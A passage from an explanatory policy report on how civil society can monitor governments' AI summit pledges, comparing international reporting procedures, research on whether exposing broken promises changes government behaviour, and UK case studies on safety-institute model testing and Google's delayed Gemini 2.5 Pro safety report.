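Press reports differ on what Guterres asked governments to do and by when. UN News reports a call for governments to "begin discussions" on a framework. Xinhua and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) both report that he urged them to develop one within a year. Governments could start talks by November 2027 and still be far from a framework, so a monitor would need to check the Call itself and a transcript of his remarks.

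Either way, this is a request to governments, not a pledge by them. If there is no framework by November 2027, a shadow report can say that governments did not do what the Secretary-General asked, but not that they broke a promise. The same applies to the civil society campaign for red lines by the end of 2026. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, and the next Secretary-General may have other priorities.

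The Paris Call for AI Security, another text mentioned in Bridgetown, may contain real pledges. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. Those 18 leaders can still commit their countries, so a shadow reporter should compare what each of them signed with what their government then does.

Member states could still commit to what Guterres requested. The one-year period ends in November 2027, two months into the session in which they are due to review the Compact. If they wrote the framework into the outcome of that review, with a date and a duty to report, governments would have to account to the General Assembly for what they do at home. None of the Assembly's four main texts on AI requires this.

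## Which official bodies can receive a shadow report on AI?

Anyone can email a shadow report to the host of an AI summit, but the host has no duty to read it. Several international procedures allow independent evidence, although governments designed none of them for summit pledges. UN human rights bodies are the best route for now, because they already accept such reports and publish their findings. The Open Government Partnership, whose independent reviewers assess governments' national plans, is the best fit for voluntary promises. The Council of Europe's AI treaty includes a duty to report, but the treaty is not yet in force.

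| Procedure | What it covers | Who must report | Does it accept independent reports? | What results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN treaty bodies | Duties under one human rights treaty | States that joined the treaty | Yes | Concluding observations |
| Universal Periodic Review | A state's whole human rights record | Every UN member state | Yes | Recommendations from other governments |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | National AI policies | UNESCO's member states | No clear procedure | Probably a summary of all the state reports |
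| Council of Europe's AI treaty | AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Parties, within two years of joining | Not settled | Possibly non-binding recommendations |
| Open Government Partnership | Promises in a national action plan | Participating governments | Independent reviewers write the assessment | Ratings for ambition, completion and results |

### Treaty duties and summit pledges

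A treaty body can judge only whether a state has carried out its treaty, so it cannot rule on whether a minister kept a promise made at the AI summit in Seoul. But an organisation can raise a government's use of AI wherever it affects a right in the treaty, such as privacy or equal treatment. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child has issued a general comment on children's rights in the digital environment. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) lists that comment among the texts that the drafters of the Council's AI treaty considered.

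A submission can use a pledge to support a complaint about a treaty duty. If police use facial recognition at demonstrations, for example, an organisation would base its complaint on the rights to privacy and peaceful assembly in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and show where the police use the system and what happens to people it misidentifies. It could then quote the General Assembly's 2024 resolution, which calls for an end to the use of AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The committee would still rule only on the covenant, but a government that joined the consensus on the resolution would find it hard to claim that the standard was new to it.

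The evidence for such a report sometimes exists already. In India, the Internet Freedom Foundation has been mapping facial recognition projects, according to CIVICUS. But Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that Indian officials "call everything AI", and that a system may turn out on further questioning to be ordinary thermal imaging. An organisation that repeated the official label could accuse a government of misusing AI when the system does not use any.

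Other pledges are too loosely connected to any treaty for this to work. An organisation could argue that the right to life obliges a government to guard against AI models that help people make biological weapons. A committee might find the connection too remote, and even if it agreed, it would not say whether the Seoul ministers had produced the proposals they pledged on severe-risk thresholds.

It is unclear how often organisations already raise AI with treaty bodies. Venturini and Meira (2026), in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, want AI-related harms to become "a permanent part of their work", which suggests they think this hasn't happened yet. The process is also slow, and a police force could replace its facial recognition system before the government replies to a complaint about it. In the German case on intersex people, the government's written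 reply came three years after the association's first submission.

### The Universal Periodic Review

In the Universal Periodic Review, governments examine one another's human rights records at the UN Human Rights Council. Each UN member state is due for review roughly every five years. Organisations send reports to the UN human rights office, which summarises them for the reviewing governments. Those governments then make recommendations, and the state under review announces which ones it supports.

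One advantage of this procedure over the treaty bodies is that an organisation could cite a summit declaration directly, at least where the pledge bears on human rights. The council's rules include voluntary pledges and commitments among the standards for a review, alongside the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the treaties the state has joined.

However, the reviewers are governments, and many of them signed the same declarations. A government that did nothing about the Seoul thresholds is unlikely to question another's inaction on them. Organisations would probably do better to ask a friendly embassy to recommend something narrower, such as a public register of the AI systems that the police use. If the state under review accepted, it would have promised an observable result from a named actor, which organisations could check at the next review.

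### UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It is not a treaty, so governments are free not to follow it, but UNESCO's constitution requires them to report on what they have done about the organisation's recommendations. Governments have no duty to follow the commitments they make at AI summits or to report on them.

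Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, said it would ask its 193 members to "report regularly on their progress and practices", according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. Parts of the recommendation are specific enough to check. For example, governments that write rules against social scoring or mass surveillance should ensure that a human always bears ultimate responsibility, and should never give an AI system legal personality.

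No response rate or combined report for the AI recommendation appears to be public. The nearest comparison is UNESCO's recommendation on open science, which members adopted at the same session in 2021. By June 2025, 77 countries had reported on it, according to UNESCO's *A step towards global open science monitoring* (2025):

77 ÷ 193 ≈ 40%

If governments treat AI the same way, more than half of them will not report in the first round. A shadow report would be most useful in those countries, but it would have no official account to respond to.

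According to Japan's National Diet Library, UNESCO combined the 77 open science reports into one document on the main trends, which was due to go to its executive board and general conference in autumn 2025. Such a document can show that many governments have the same difficulty, but it is not an assessment of any one of them. UNESCO found that reporting raised awareness and led to policy changes, though it was describing its own process.

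UNESCO also offers governments a readiness assessment, which it describes as one of its tools for putting the AI recommendation into practice. The assessment helps a country find its own weaknesses. Where it is public, an organisation could ask a year or two later what the government did about each weakness.

Civil society can take part in UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which met in Riyadh in September 2026. Asa Regner, UNESCO's deputy director-general, said there that the forum would explore how to put ethical principles into practice, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). But the forum is for discussion, and nobody there compares a government's report with an independent one. An organisation that wants UNESCO to see its evidence therefore has to approach UNESCO staff or its own country's delegation informally.

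### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of European states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first legally binding treaty on AI, and it is open to countries outside Europe. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The others include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan. Seven of the 28 countries that first agreed the Bletchley Declaration have signed the treaty individually.

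Signing does not make the treaty binding. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and was still the only signatory to have done so in late October, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Once the requirement is met, there is a three-month wait, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month.

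Suppose that four more signatories, three of them members, ratified on 15 December 2026. This is the earliest realistic timetable:

- 1 April 2027: the treaty enters into force
- by 1 April 2028: the parties adopt their rules of procedure
- by 1 April 2029: the first state reports are due

Even if four governments act quickly, the first reports could therefore arrive more than five years after the Bletchley summit. In the meantime, a British organisation could ask why its government has still not ratified the treaty it signed in September 2024.

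#### What the parties would report on

Each party must report what it has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and to deal with the risks from private companies. Its report would be useful evidence of whether it has kept the Bletchley pledge to build risk-based policies, because article 16 of the treaty requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The same article requires each party to assess whether it needs to ban or suspend certain uses of AI. The government decides which uses are unacceptable, but an outsider could at least check whether it made the assessment.

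The treaty is less relevant to the pledges on frontier AI because it excludes national defence and most research and development on systems not yet available for use. An AI safety institute's secret tests of an unreleased model would mostly fall outside it.

The rules on companies also differ between parties, because each can choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to them in full or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose full application when it signed and Ukraine chose other measures, while the EU declared that it would apply the obligations through its AI Act. A shadow reporter would have to read a party's declaration before accusing it of a breach. A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, regretted that the draft treaty did not cover public and private actors equally. It hoped that peer pressure and the duty to report would bring progress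 over time.

#### Who would read an independent report

The state reports would go to a Conference of the Parties, which, unlike a UN treaty body, consists of government representatives. The conference can recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty. According to the Council of Europe, these recommendations are not legally binding, though parties should take them into account in good faith. The conference has no fixed calendar. The secretary general calls a meeting when necessary, or when most of the parties or the organisation's Committee of Ministers ask for one.

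One of the conference's tasks is to make it easier to cooperate with "relevant stakeholders", including through public hearings "where appropriate", but this gives outside organisations no right to be heard. The drafters expected non-governmental organisations to make the follow-up more effective. Whether those organisations can submit written reports, and whether anyone has to consider them, depends on the rules of procedure. The parties have to adopt these by consensus, so a single government could block a rule that gave organisations generous access. Organisations that want a formal role should ask the governments now deciding whether to ratify, before the parties agree the rules.

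National bodies may be more useful, because a national regulator can demand documents from a ministry, which a conference of governments in Strasbourg is unlikely to do. Each party must have at least one independent and impartial mechanism to oversee compliance, with enough powers, expertise and money. This can be an existing body, such as a data protection authority. People whose rights an AI system has violated must also be able to complain to the competent authorities, and some countries may let public interest organisations complain too.

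### Summit pledges in the Open Government Partnership

The Open Government Partnership (OGP) has shown how independent reviewers can assess voluntary summit pledges. Member governments write action plans with civil society, and the OGP's Independent Reporting Mechanism assesses what those governments do. Some governments included in these plans promises they had made at the Summit for Democracy, a series of meetings the United States launched in 2021.

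The Open Government Partnership's *OGP Commitments that Include a Summit Pledge* lists 42 such commitments by 15 countries. The United States made ten, Slovakia six, and the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia three each. Half concern corruption. Australia promised legal requirements to disclose who really owns a company, and the Czech Republic a law to protect whistleblowers. An outsider can easily check whether either country has passed its law. Canada's promise to support research and journalism against online disinformation is less specific, but still more specific than the Paris summit's pledge to "keep addressing" AI's risks to information integrity.

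The reviewers assess completion, ambition and early results separately. They label a commitment "Complete" if the government has substantially or fully carried it out by the end of the plan, "Ambitious" if it could greatly change how government works, and "Early Results" if it has already led to significant improvements. A trivial promise can therefore be labelled "Complete" without receiving the other two labels. The Toronto compliance scores for the G7 do not make this distinction. "Pending Review" means that nobody has assessed the commitment yet. "None" means that the reviewers have found no evidence of ambition, completion or results so far. They may not have looked for all three, so "None" does not mean that the government broke the commitment.

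Governments have also put promises about AI and algorithms into these plans. The United Kingdom's 2021 to 2023 plan included one on transparency about the algorithms that public bodies use. A public AI register would suit the format well. Campaigners in Slovenia have won a government commitment to one, according to an article that CIVICUS cites, but that alone does not mean OGP's reviewers will assess it.

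The same approach could work for the AI summits. After the Geneva summit, a government could take a joint promise from the declaration and put its own share of the work, with a deadline, in its next action plan. This would supply most of what the declarations lack without requiring a new treaty or body.

But reviewers can assess only the pledges in a government's plan, and the government chooses those. It would presumably leave out the ones it doesn't want to be held to. Civil society groups help to write the plans, so they could press for the missing pledges and publish a list of those the government refused. Reviewers also cannot cover governments outside the partnership. China and India, for example, have never joined, and they are two of the most important governments at the summits.

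### Does AI need an accountability body of its own?

Three weeks after the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Jamila Venturini and Marina Meira of the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales proposed a permanent international mechanism to document the harms of AI. They see it as a second pillar beside the UN's scientific panel, which has to wait for research and look for consensus, while the people whom an AI system harms often notice much sooner. Venturini and Meira give the example of a data centre, which does far more damage in a region already short of water. People living nearby would notice this, though a global review of the evidence might miss it.

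The plan would give community groups, journalists, trade unions and independent researchers steady funding, shared standards for documenting harm, and formal channels for bringing their evidence into international decisions. Many organisations now publish careful reports that no official body has to respond to, and the plan would solve this problem.

The main objection is that such a body would duplicate existing ones. Treaty bodies and the Universal Periodic Review already receive evidence and make recommendations, and a new institution could compete with them for money and attention. It might also give governments an excuse to send awkward questions about AI elsewhere. Venturini and Meira largely accept this, writing that their mechanism need not be a new institution and that governments should give the existing human rights bodies more resources, stronger mandates and better coordination.

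I find the objection convincing for harms to human rights, but less so for summit pledges. An AI system can harm people without its government having broken a summit pledge, and when the Seoul ministers apparently failed to produce their proposals on thresholds, no identifiable victim could complain. A mechanism for documenting harms would probably not have recorded this failure, and neither would the independent oversight that Guterres requested in Bridgetown, which was for advanced AI models rather than governments. Someone would still need to receive reports on the pledges, though a small office attached to the summits could do that.

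Any of these bodies would also need organisations able to send it reports. In the CIVICUS survey, only 17 per cent of respondents said their organisations try to influence how others develop, use or regulate AI, and about a third would like to. They mostly lack money and trained staff, and some fear retaliation if they question how their government uses AI. A Nigerian respondent described a "severe talent scarcity" in people who can audit AI systems. Verma said funders pay readily for work with AI companies or on safety institutes, but not for research into whether the police or welfare offices need AI at all. A grant to hire one researcher would probably help many of these groups more than a new committee in Geneva would.

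## Does exposing broken promises change what governments do?

A shadow report is worth the work mainly if governments behave differently afterwards. Researchers have studied this for decades in human rights, and campaigners against landmines and corruption have some experience of it. Governments sometimes respond, most often when people in their own country take up the criticism and when it is repeated year after year. Many ignore it, and a few have become more repressive. In almost every study, it is hard to tell whether exposure caused a change or the governments that changed were already willing to.

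### Repeated reviews and women's rights

The most encouraging evidence concerns reviews by the UN women's rights committee, which heard the complaint about intersex people in Germany. In *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights*, Creamer and Simmons (2018) compiled the history of governments' reports to the committee and found that repeated reviews had a significant positive effect on women's rights. Creamer and Simmons (2020) note in *The Proof is in the Process* that repeated reviews were also associated with fewer abuses such as torture, which a different committee monitors.

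Their explanation is mostly about domestic politics. *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, a summary by Simmons's law school of the 2018 study, gives some details. The two researchers read all 621 reports that governments submitted from 1982 to 2014. Civil society organisations submitted 1,026 shadow reports on the 182 state reports from 2007 onwards, an average of between five and six each, and about a third came from domestic groups. The researchers also searched the main newspapers of 15 Latin American countries and found that the reviews generated public discussion, though more in some countries than in others. In Argentina, legislators often cited specific provisions of the convention when they passed reforms after the country's 2002 review.

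Citation counts can be a misleading measure of a treaty's effect, as in Mexico. Its legislators referred to the convention and the committee more often than any others in the region, but discrimination and violence against women persisted for the first twenty years after the country joined.

The main weakness, for anyone thinking of writing a shadow report, is that the researchers measured the effect of the whole review process rather than of shadow reports alone. Governments might improve because officials had to collect statistics they had never collected before, in which case the reviews would work just as well without civil society. In the 2020 article, Creamer and Simmons describe four ways reporting could improve rights, including learning by officials and pressure from domestic groups, but they acknowledge that they did not run causal tests on each one. The 1,026 shadow reports show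 that many organisations thought the work worthwhile, but not that it changed a law.

The Dutch legal scholar Jasper Krommendijk studied in detail how the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland responded to UN treaty bodies in *The Domestic Impact and Effectiveness of the Process of State Reporting* (2014). A follow-up article, *The (In)effectiveness of UN Human Rights Treaty Body Recommendations* (2015), examines which factors make a recommendation effective. Many recommendations had little effect, even though all three countries are stable democracies with capable civil services. Those that did have an effect usually had domestic organisations or members of parliament pressing for them.

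Three rich democracies are a small and unusual sample. Their governments may have had less to fix, or been more confident that they knew better than the committee. This could explain why Krommendijk's results are less encouraging than those of Creamer and Simmons, whose average includes many countries with more room to improve. But both sets of research suggest that it is people inside the country who turn a committee's finding into policy.

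### When abuses rise after criticism

Most public criticism of governments comes without a dialogue or a timetable. In *Sticks and Stones*, Hafner-Burton (2008) studied what happened after such criticism in 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. For each country and year, she recorded criticism from Amnesty International, the magazines Newsweek and The Economist, and the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then compared it with repression in later years, measured on two scales, one from 0 to 8 for "political terror", such as killing, torture and disappearances, and one from 0 to 6 for abuses of political rights, such as rigged elections. She accounted for past repression, democracy, wealth, population and war.

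Governments often improved political rights after the criticism, for instance by holding elections. They rarely stopped the terror, and torture and disappearances in particular sometimes increased. But the changes were small. She estimated that five years after the criticism, terror was about 0.2 points higher and abuses of political rights were 0.07 points lower. After ten years, neither estimate was statistically significant. Her main estimates for the year after the criticism also showed no statistically significant improvement in political rights.

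Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. A president can change an election law more easily than control every police officer, prison guard and militia, so some governments reform what they can. Others use terror to cancel out reforms they made only to please their critics.

She finds both in Nigeria. Sani Abacha, the military ruler until 1998, held local elections while terrorising citizens to keep them from the polls. He also issued a video and a book blaming the country's bad image on foreign propaganda. Olusegun Obasanjo, the elected president who took power soon afterwards, opened investigations into past abuses and fired senior military officials, but could not disarm the groups fighting in the Niger Delta and elsewhere. Almost 1,000 people died within a few months of the transition.

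It is unclear how much of the increase in terror the criticism caused. Hafner-Burton acknowledges that governments might have used even more terror if nobody had criticised them. Closer scrutiny may also uncover more abuses, which would appear in the data as an increase in abuse. She tried to isolate the effect of criticism by using factors that attract it but should not themselves cause repression, such as how often a country fails to vote at the UN. These factors predicted criticism too weakly to establish its effect on terror, and she advises particular caution about that result.

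She also found that democracies did not respond better to criticism than other countries, and neither did countries that had joined the relevant human rights treaties. This is some evidence against the idea that domestic politics makes exposure work. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* summarises a study that found a larger role for domestic groups. Its researchers used Reuters reports to track human rights organisations' actions towards roughly 130 states from 1992 to 2004. Criticism helped if such organisations were also active inside the country, or if other governments and groups joined in. Organisations' activity inside a country is a more direct measure of domestic pressure than whether the country is a democracy. But organisations can work openly only where a government tolerates them, and a tolerant government may be more likely to improve in any case.

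### Allies and adversaries

While working for a human rights organisation focused on women in Muslim-majority countries, the political scientist Rochelle Terman found that shaming was often counterproductive, according to UChicago News. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), she uses cross-national data, survey experiments and case studies to explain why. Governments tend to make concessions when allies criticise them, because they want to preserve the relationship, and to defy criticism from adversaries.

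Aloisi's (2024) review of the book describes several of its cases. After American criticism over the murder of journalist Jamal Khashoggi, Saudi Arabia released some political dissidents. When Western governments condemned Iran for sentencing Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani to death by stoning, Iran accused them of propaganda and pointed to executions in the United States. Uganda's president signed an anti-homosexuality law very publicly to show that the country would not accept foreign interference.

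The cases also show that governments often criticise adversaries, who probably won't listen, but seldom criticise allies, who might. The same pattern appears in the Universal Periodic Review, where governments made over 40,000 recommendations in the first two rounds. They went easier on their strategic partners, but governments under review were more likely to accept a recommendation when it came from a partner.

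Accepting a recommendation is only another promise, though, so these figures do not show which governments changed their behaviour. The case studies cover real changes but are too few to rule out other causes. Terman thinks Saudi Arabia would have reformed more if the Biden administration had kept up the pressure, which is plausible but impossible to check.

Most of this research is about governments criticising other governments. A civil society organisation is not an ally or adversary in the same sense, but a government can easily portray it as a foreign agent. This happened in Nigeria after a court sentenced Amina Lawal to death by stoning for adultery in 2002. The international campaign to save her included incorrect information about the case and stereotypes about Muslims and Nigerians. Critics accused local activists of helping foreigners spread falsehoods. The local groups suffered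 retaliation and asked for the international pressure to stop. A factual error in a shadow report can therefore harm people other than its author.

### The American grades on human trafficking

The US State Department publishes an annual report that grades other governments on their efforts against human trafficking. It places them in tiers, with a "watch list" for those close to the lowest tier, where governments can lose some American aid. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons tested whether the grades had any effect. They compared when countries entered the report with when they made trafficking a crime. Countries were more likely to criminalize trafficking once the report covered them, and also after the State Department put them on the watch list.

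This looks like good evidence for grading, but it is hard to separate the effect of embarrassment from the effects of the threat to aid and the wish to stay on good terms with Washington. A non-profit that graded governments in the same way could only embarrass them. A government can also pass a law against trafficking and prosecute nobody. This is a serious concern because the governments in Hafner-Burton's study seemed to find it easier to make changes on paper than in practice.

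Other scholars doubt that shaming generally has much effect. Snyder (2019) notes that Kelley and Simmons, among others, see benefits in such ratings, but he thinks social science offers "at best tenuous support" for a shaming strategy. He points to the Trump administration's separation of asylum-seeking parents from their children, which drew intense criticism with unimpressive results.

### The Landmine Monitor

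The Landmine Monitor is probably the best-known case of civil society monitoring a whole treaty. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, set it up in 1998 to check whether governments were complying with the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. Its researchers, many of whom live in the countries they cover, collect information from ministries, UN agencies, mine clearance organisations, the press and field visits. Editors check this information and publish it in country profiles and a yearly global report. The Monitor also covers countries that never joined the treaty, so readers can compare members with non-members.

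The treaty has no permanent inspectorate, so diplomats use the Monitor as a reference when they meet to discuss progress. A government that claims to have destroyed its stockpile may find a different figure in a document that every other delegation has read. Several governments help fund the Monitor, which shows that they find it useful but also gives its editors a reason to stay on good terms with them.

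The Monitor's researchers have a much easier task than anyone tracking a voluntary declaration, because the treaty supplies most of what they need. Members have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten years to clear mined areas, although they can ask for more time to finish clearance. They must also report every year on the mines they hold and the areas still to be cleared, so a government that fails to report has broken a specific duty.

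It is much harder to say how many mines governments destroyed because of the Monitor. The treaty, the campaign and the monitoring began at about the same time and covered the same countries, so researchers can't compare monitored treaty members with unmonitored ones. A binding treaty also doesn't guarantee lasting compliance, even with monitoring. In 2025, after two and a half decades of monitoring, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states openly gave notice under the treaty's rules that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia.

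### Tracking the London anti-corruption pledges

The closest parallel to a tracker for the AI summits is Transparency International's monitoring of commitments from the Anti-Corruption Summit in London in May 2016. There, 43 governments and six international organisations made 648 commitments. Transparency International monitored 453 of them, about 70 per cent, through its chapters and partners in 27 countries. Its *3 things we've learned since the Anti-Corruption Summit in London 2016* (2017) gives the results after about a year. The monitors used public information, such as news reports and government statements, to label each commitment complete, ongoing, underway, overdue or inactive. The chapters in the United Kingdom, Afghanistan, Ghana and Kenya also published their own trackers.

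Work was under way on at least two thirds of the pledges, though this is a generous measure because it seems to include "ongoing" pledges, which have no fixed end date. Fewer pledges were complete, and Spain and Indonesia together accounted for more than half of the completed ones. In the United States, Switzerland and Japan, two thirds of the pledges were inactive.

The United Kingdom, which hosted the summit, was behind schedule or overdue on six of its 15 commitments. Transparency International also thought the UK's international leadership against corruption had weakened. The governments of the UK, the United States and Ghana had all changed since the summit, and so had their resolve to follow through.

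Perhaps the most surprising result is that governments had completed one in five of the pledges that the chapters classed as ambitious, but only one in ten of those classed as not ambitious. The Toronto scores for the G7 show a smaller gap in the same direction. Transparency International concluded that more countries should be more ambitious. But governments had completed only 4 per cent of the "somewhat ambitious" pledges, so completion did not simply rise with ambition. If Spain and Indonesia made many of the ambitious pledges, the higher completion rate may be due more to those two countries than to ambition.

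In London, each country issued its own statement, so the tracker's monitors knew which government had promised what. Nobody would have that advantage at the AI summits so far. Transparency International thinks separate statements also let countries be more ambitious than they could be in a declaration that everyone has to agree on.

The exercise is weak evidence that tracking works. Transparency International hoped that publicity would encourage governments to act, but it did not compare the pledges it tracked with similar ones it didn't track. A count after one year also cannot show whether governments carried on once the monitoring stopped. That would require another count several years later, using the same pledges and definitions.

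### Would these governments have acted anyway?

Governments that respond to exposure may be the ones that were about to act anyway. Social scientists call this a selection problem, and it affects every study described here.

Suppose a monitor publicly criticises 20 governments for missing a deadline, and eight of them do the work within a year. The monitor might claim a success rate of 40 per cent. But if six out of 20 similar governments also did the work without any criticism, exposure probably made a difference to only two:

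8 ÷ 20 − 6 ÷ 20 = 10 percentage points

The monitor cannot see this from its own records, because the eight successes look the same whatever caused them.

Transparency International explains its results by saying that countries with genuine political will made ambitious commitments and kept them. If that is right, political will produced both the pledge and the action, so persuading a reluctant government to sign a more ambitious pledge might achieve nothing.

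Creamer and Simmons have a partial answer for treaty reviews. Countries that report to the committees start out no better at respecting rights than countries that do not, which rules out the simplest objection, that only countries with good records take part. But two countries can start with equally bad records while only one has a government that wants to improve. *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), their earlier study of the torture convention, found that a government's commitment to human rights and its institutional capacity strongly affect whether it submits a report. Both could also lead it to treat people better, with or without a committee.

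Public shaming can look worse than it is because of how critics choose their targets. If they speak up when a situation is deteriorating, abuses will often be higher the next year whatever they do. But critics do not simply choose the worst offenders. According to Hafner-Burton, only three of the eleven countries with the worst score for political terror in 2000 were among the ten targets of Amnesty International's most intense campaigns that year. Those ten included the United Kingdom and the United States. Selection could therefore make shaming look either better or worse than it is, depending on why an organisation picked a country.

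A monitor could reduce the problem by choosing at random which pledges to publicise first. Transparency International left 195 of the London commitments out of its sample. If it had chosen them at random and checked them a year later without publicising the results, comparing their completion rate with that of the publicised commitments would have given fairly good evidence of publicity's effect. Such an experiment would cost little more than an ordinary tracker, but the organisation would have to hold back some findings for a year, which campaigners would understandably dislike.

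### Conditions under which exposure works

Five conditions recur in this research. Researchers have not tested them together, so nobody knows how many a shadow report needs or which matters most.

| Condition | Evidence | What to check for an AI pledge |
|---|---|---|
| A domestic audience | Press and parliaments in Latin America; treaty-body findings in three democracies | Do local organisations, journalists or members of parliament follow the subject? |
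| Specific pledges | Landmine deadlines; separate country statements in London | Does the text say who will do what, and by when? |
| Repetition | Women's rights reviews; yearly reports on trafficking and landmines | Will someone check the same pledge again, and will the government expect it? |
| A credible source | Responses to allies and adversaries; the Lawal campaign | Can the government dismiss the critics as rivals, or find errors in their work? |
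| A cost to ignoring it | American trafficking grades; Saudi concessions to an ally | Would the government lose money, votes or a relationship it values? |

The evidence for repetition is the strongest, because it comes from statistics on many countries over three decades. The case for specific pledges relies more on common sense, because none of these studies tests separately whether governments are more likely to act on a specific pledge after someone exposes them for breaking it.

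The conditions can also work against each other. A rival power may be able to impose the most serious consequences on a government, but its criticism is also the easiest to dismiss. Local organisations usually have more credibility with the public, but they can impose few consequences on their own and may face retaliation.

A government's capacity also matters, as Obasanjo's difficulties in Nigeria show. A government without the staff or authority to keep a promise may accept every criticism and still change nothing. A shadow reporter would have to check whether a government is able to keep an AI pledge before expecting exposure to change how it handles that pledge.

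## How have governments responded when gaps on AI were exposed?

Governments have seldom closed a gap in their AI promises because someone exposed it. Nine cases have public records of both the exposure and the government's response. In six, the government did not answer the question, disputed the problem or talked about a different promise. Something changed in the other three, but exposure may have had little to do with it.

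The responses fall into five kinds:

- silence, where the government does not reply or replies without answering the question (three cases)
- denial, where it disputes that there is a gap (one case)
- redefining the pledge, where it answers about a different or easier promise (two cases)
- a change of procedure, where it alters how it tests, reports or consults (one case)
- a change of substance, where it does what had been missing (two cases)

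Nine cases are too few for percentages to be meaningful, and eight of them are British. One reason so many are British is that ministers there answer written questions from members of parliament in public, so their refusals are on record when refusals elsewhere might not be.

### Which models has the British institute tested?

After Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading companies had not given the UK's institute early access to their models, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government which models the institute had tested and which developers had refused access. The committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) states that a refusal would break the agreement reportedly reached at Bletchley.

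After a general election, the new Labour government's reply came out on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the request. Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the government said many of the details were commercially sensitive and that it could not publish them. Another law firm's summary, Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, adds that the government was still working on access agreements with developers. This was a partial admission, because Rishi Sunak had announced such access in 2023.

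Members of parliament kept asking questions, and one asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied on 14 January 2026 that the government does not give "a running commentary" on tests or access, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary material. Narayan repeated that sentence on 5 March in reply to a question about xAI's chatbot, according to Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026).

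The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) includes the transcript of a live hearing four months later. In it, Narayan said the institute had evaluated all the recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. That answers part of the January question, though it leaves out xAI and Meta. A follow-up question in the hearing seems to have produced more information than two written questions had, but the government still hasn't published a list.

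At the same hearing, the MP Charlie Maynard said the institute had been unable to verify the effectiveness of GPT-5.5's final configuration, and had produced only interim results on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was short. Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models, and offered the committee further detail. Both could be right, because testers can evaluate a model and still run out of time. But Maynard had opened by wrongly saying that the institute was not testing any of these models, which gave Narayan an easier claim to rebut.

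The committee also wanted to question the institute. In September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the institute's director that the institute had not confirmed a July request for almost two months. The institute had then proposed a date when Parliament would not be sitting. This may have been poor scheduling, since the institute was dealing with an incident in its own cyber tests that summer. Still, a body the government founded to provide "publicly accountable evaluations" should be able to appear before a parliamentary committee.

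### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul, companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. According to TIME, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that there was no report because the release was "experimental". Nolan and Kahn reported on 9 April that critics saw the omission as a breach of Google's public commitments (*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025). Google published a short document on the model on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April, which mentioned external testers but did not name them.

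On 24 June an MP asked whether the technology secretary would discuss the commitments with Google. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied on 2 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the institute was holding discussions with developers. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), Clark also welcomed a safety framework that Google had recently published.

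The government was also asked what assessment it had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark's answer of 7 July, also on Parallel Parliament, repeats the first answer word for word and contains no assessment. The Seoul commitments cover both frameworks and reports on individual models, and Clark responded to a question about the reports by praising Google's work on its framework.

The government was unusually well placed to answer properly, because the British institute knew whether and when it had received the model. Part of the dispute was whether Google had disclosed any government involvement in testing it.

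The campaign group PauseAI UK raised the matter again on 29 August with an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive. Press reports gave 60 signatories, but PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for safety reports, and name the agencies that test each model and give the dates of testing.

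Google denied breaking its promise. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, quotes a spokesperson who said that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by the British institute. But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release. It also named three other testers, after failing to answer an earlier media question about whether governments had received the model.

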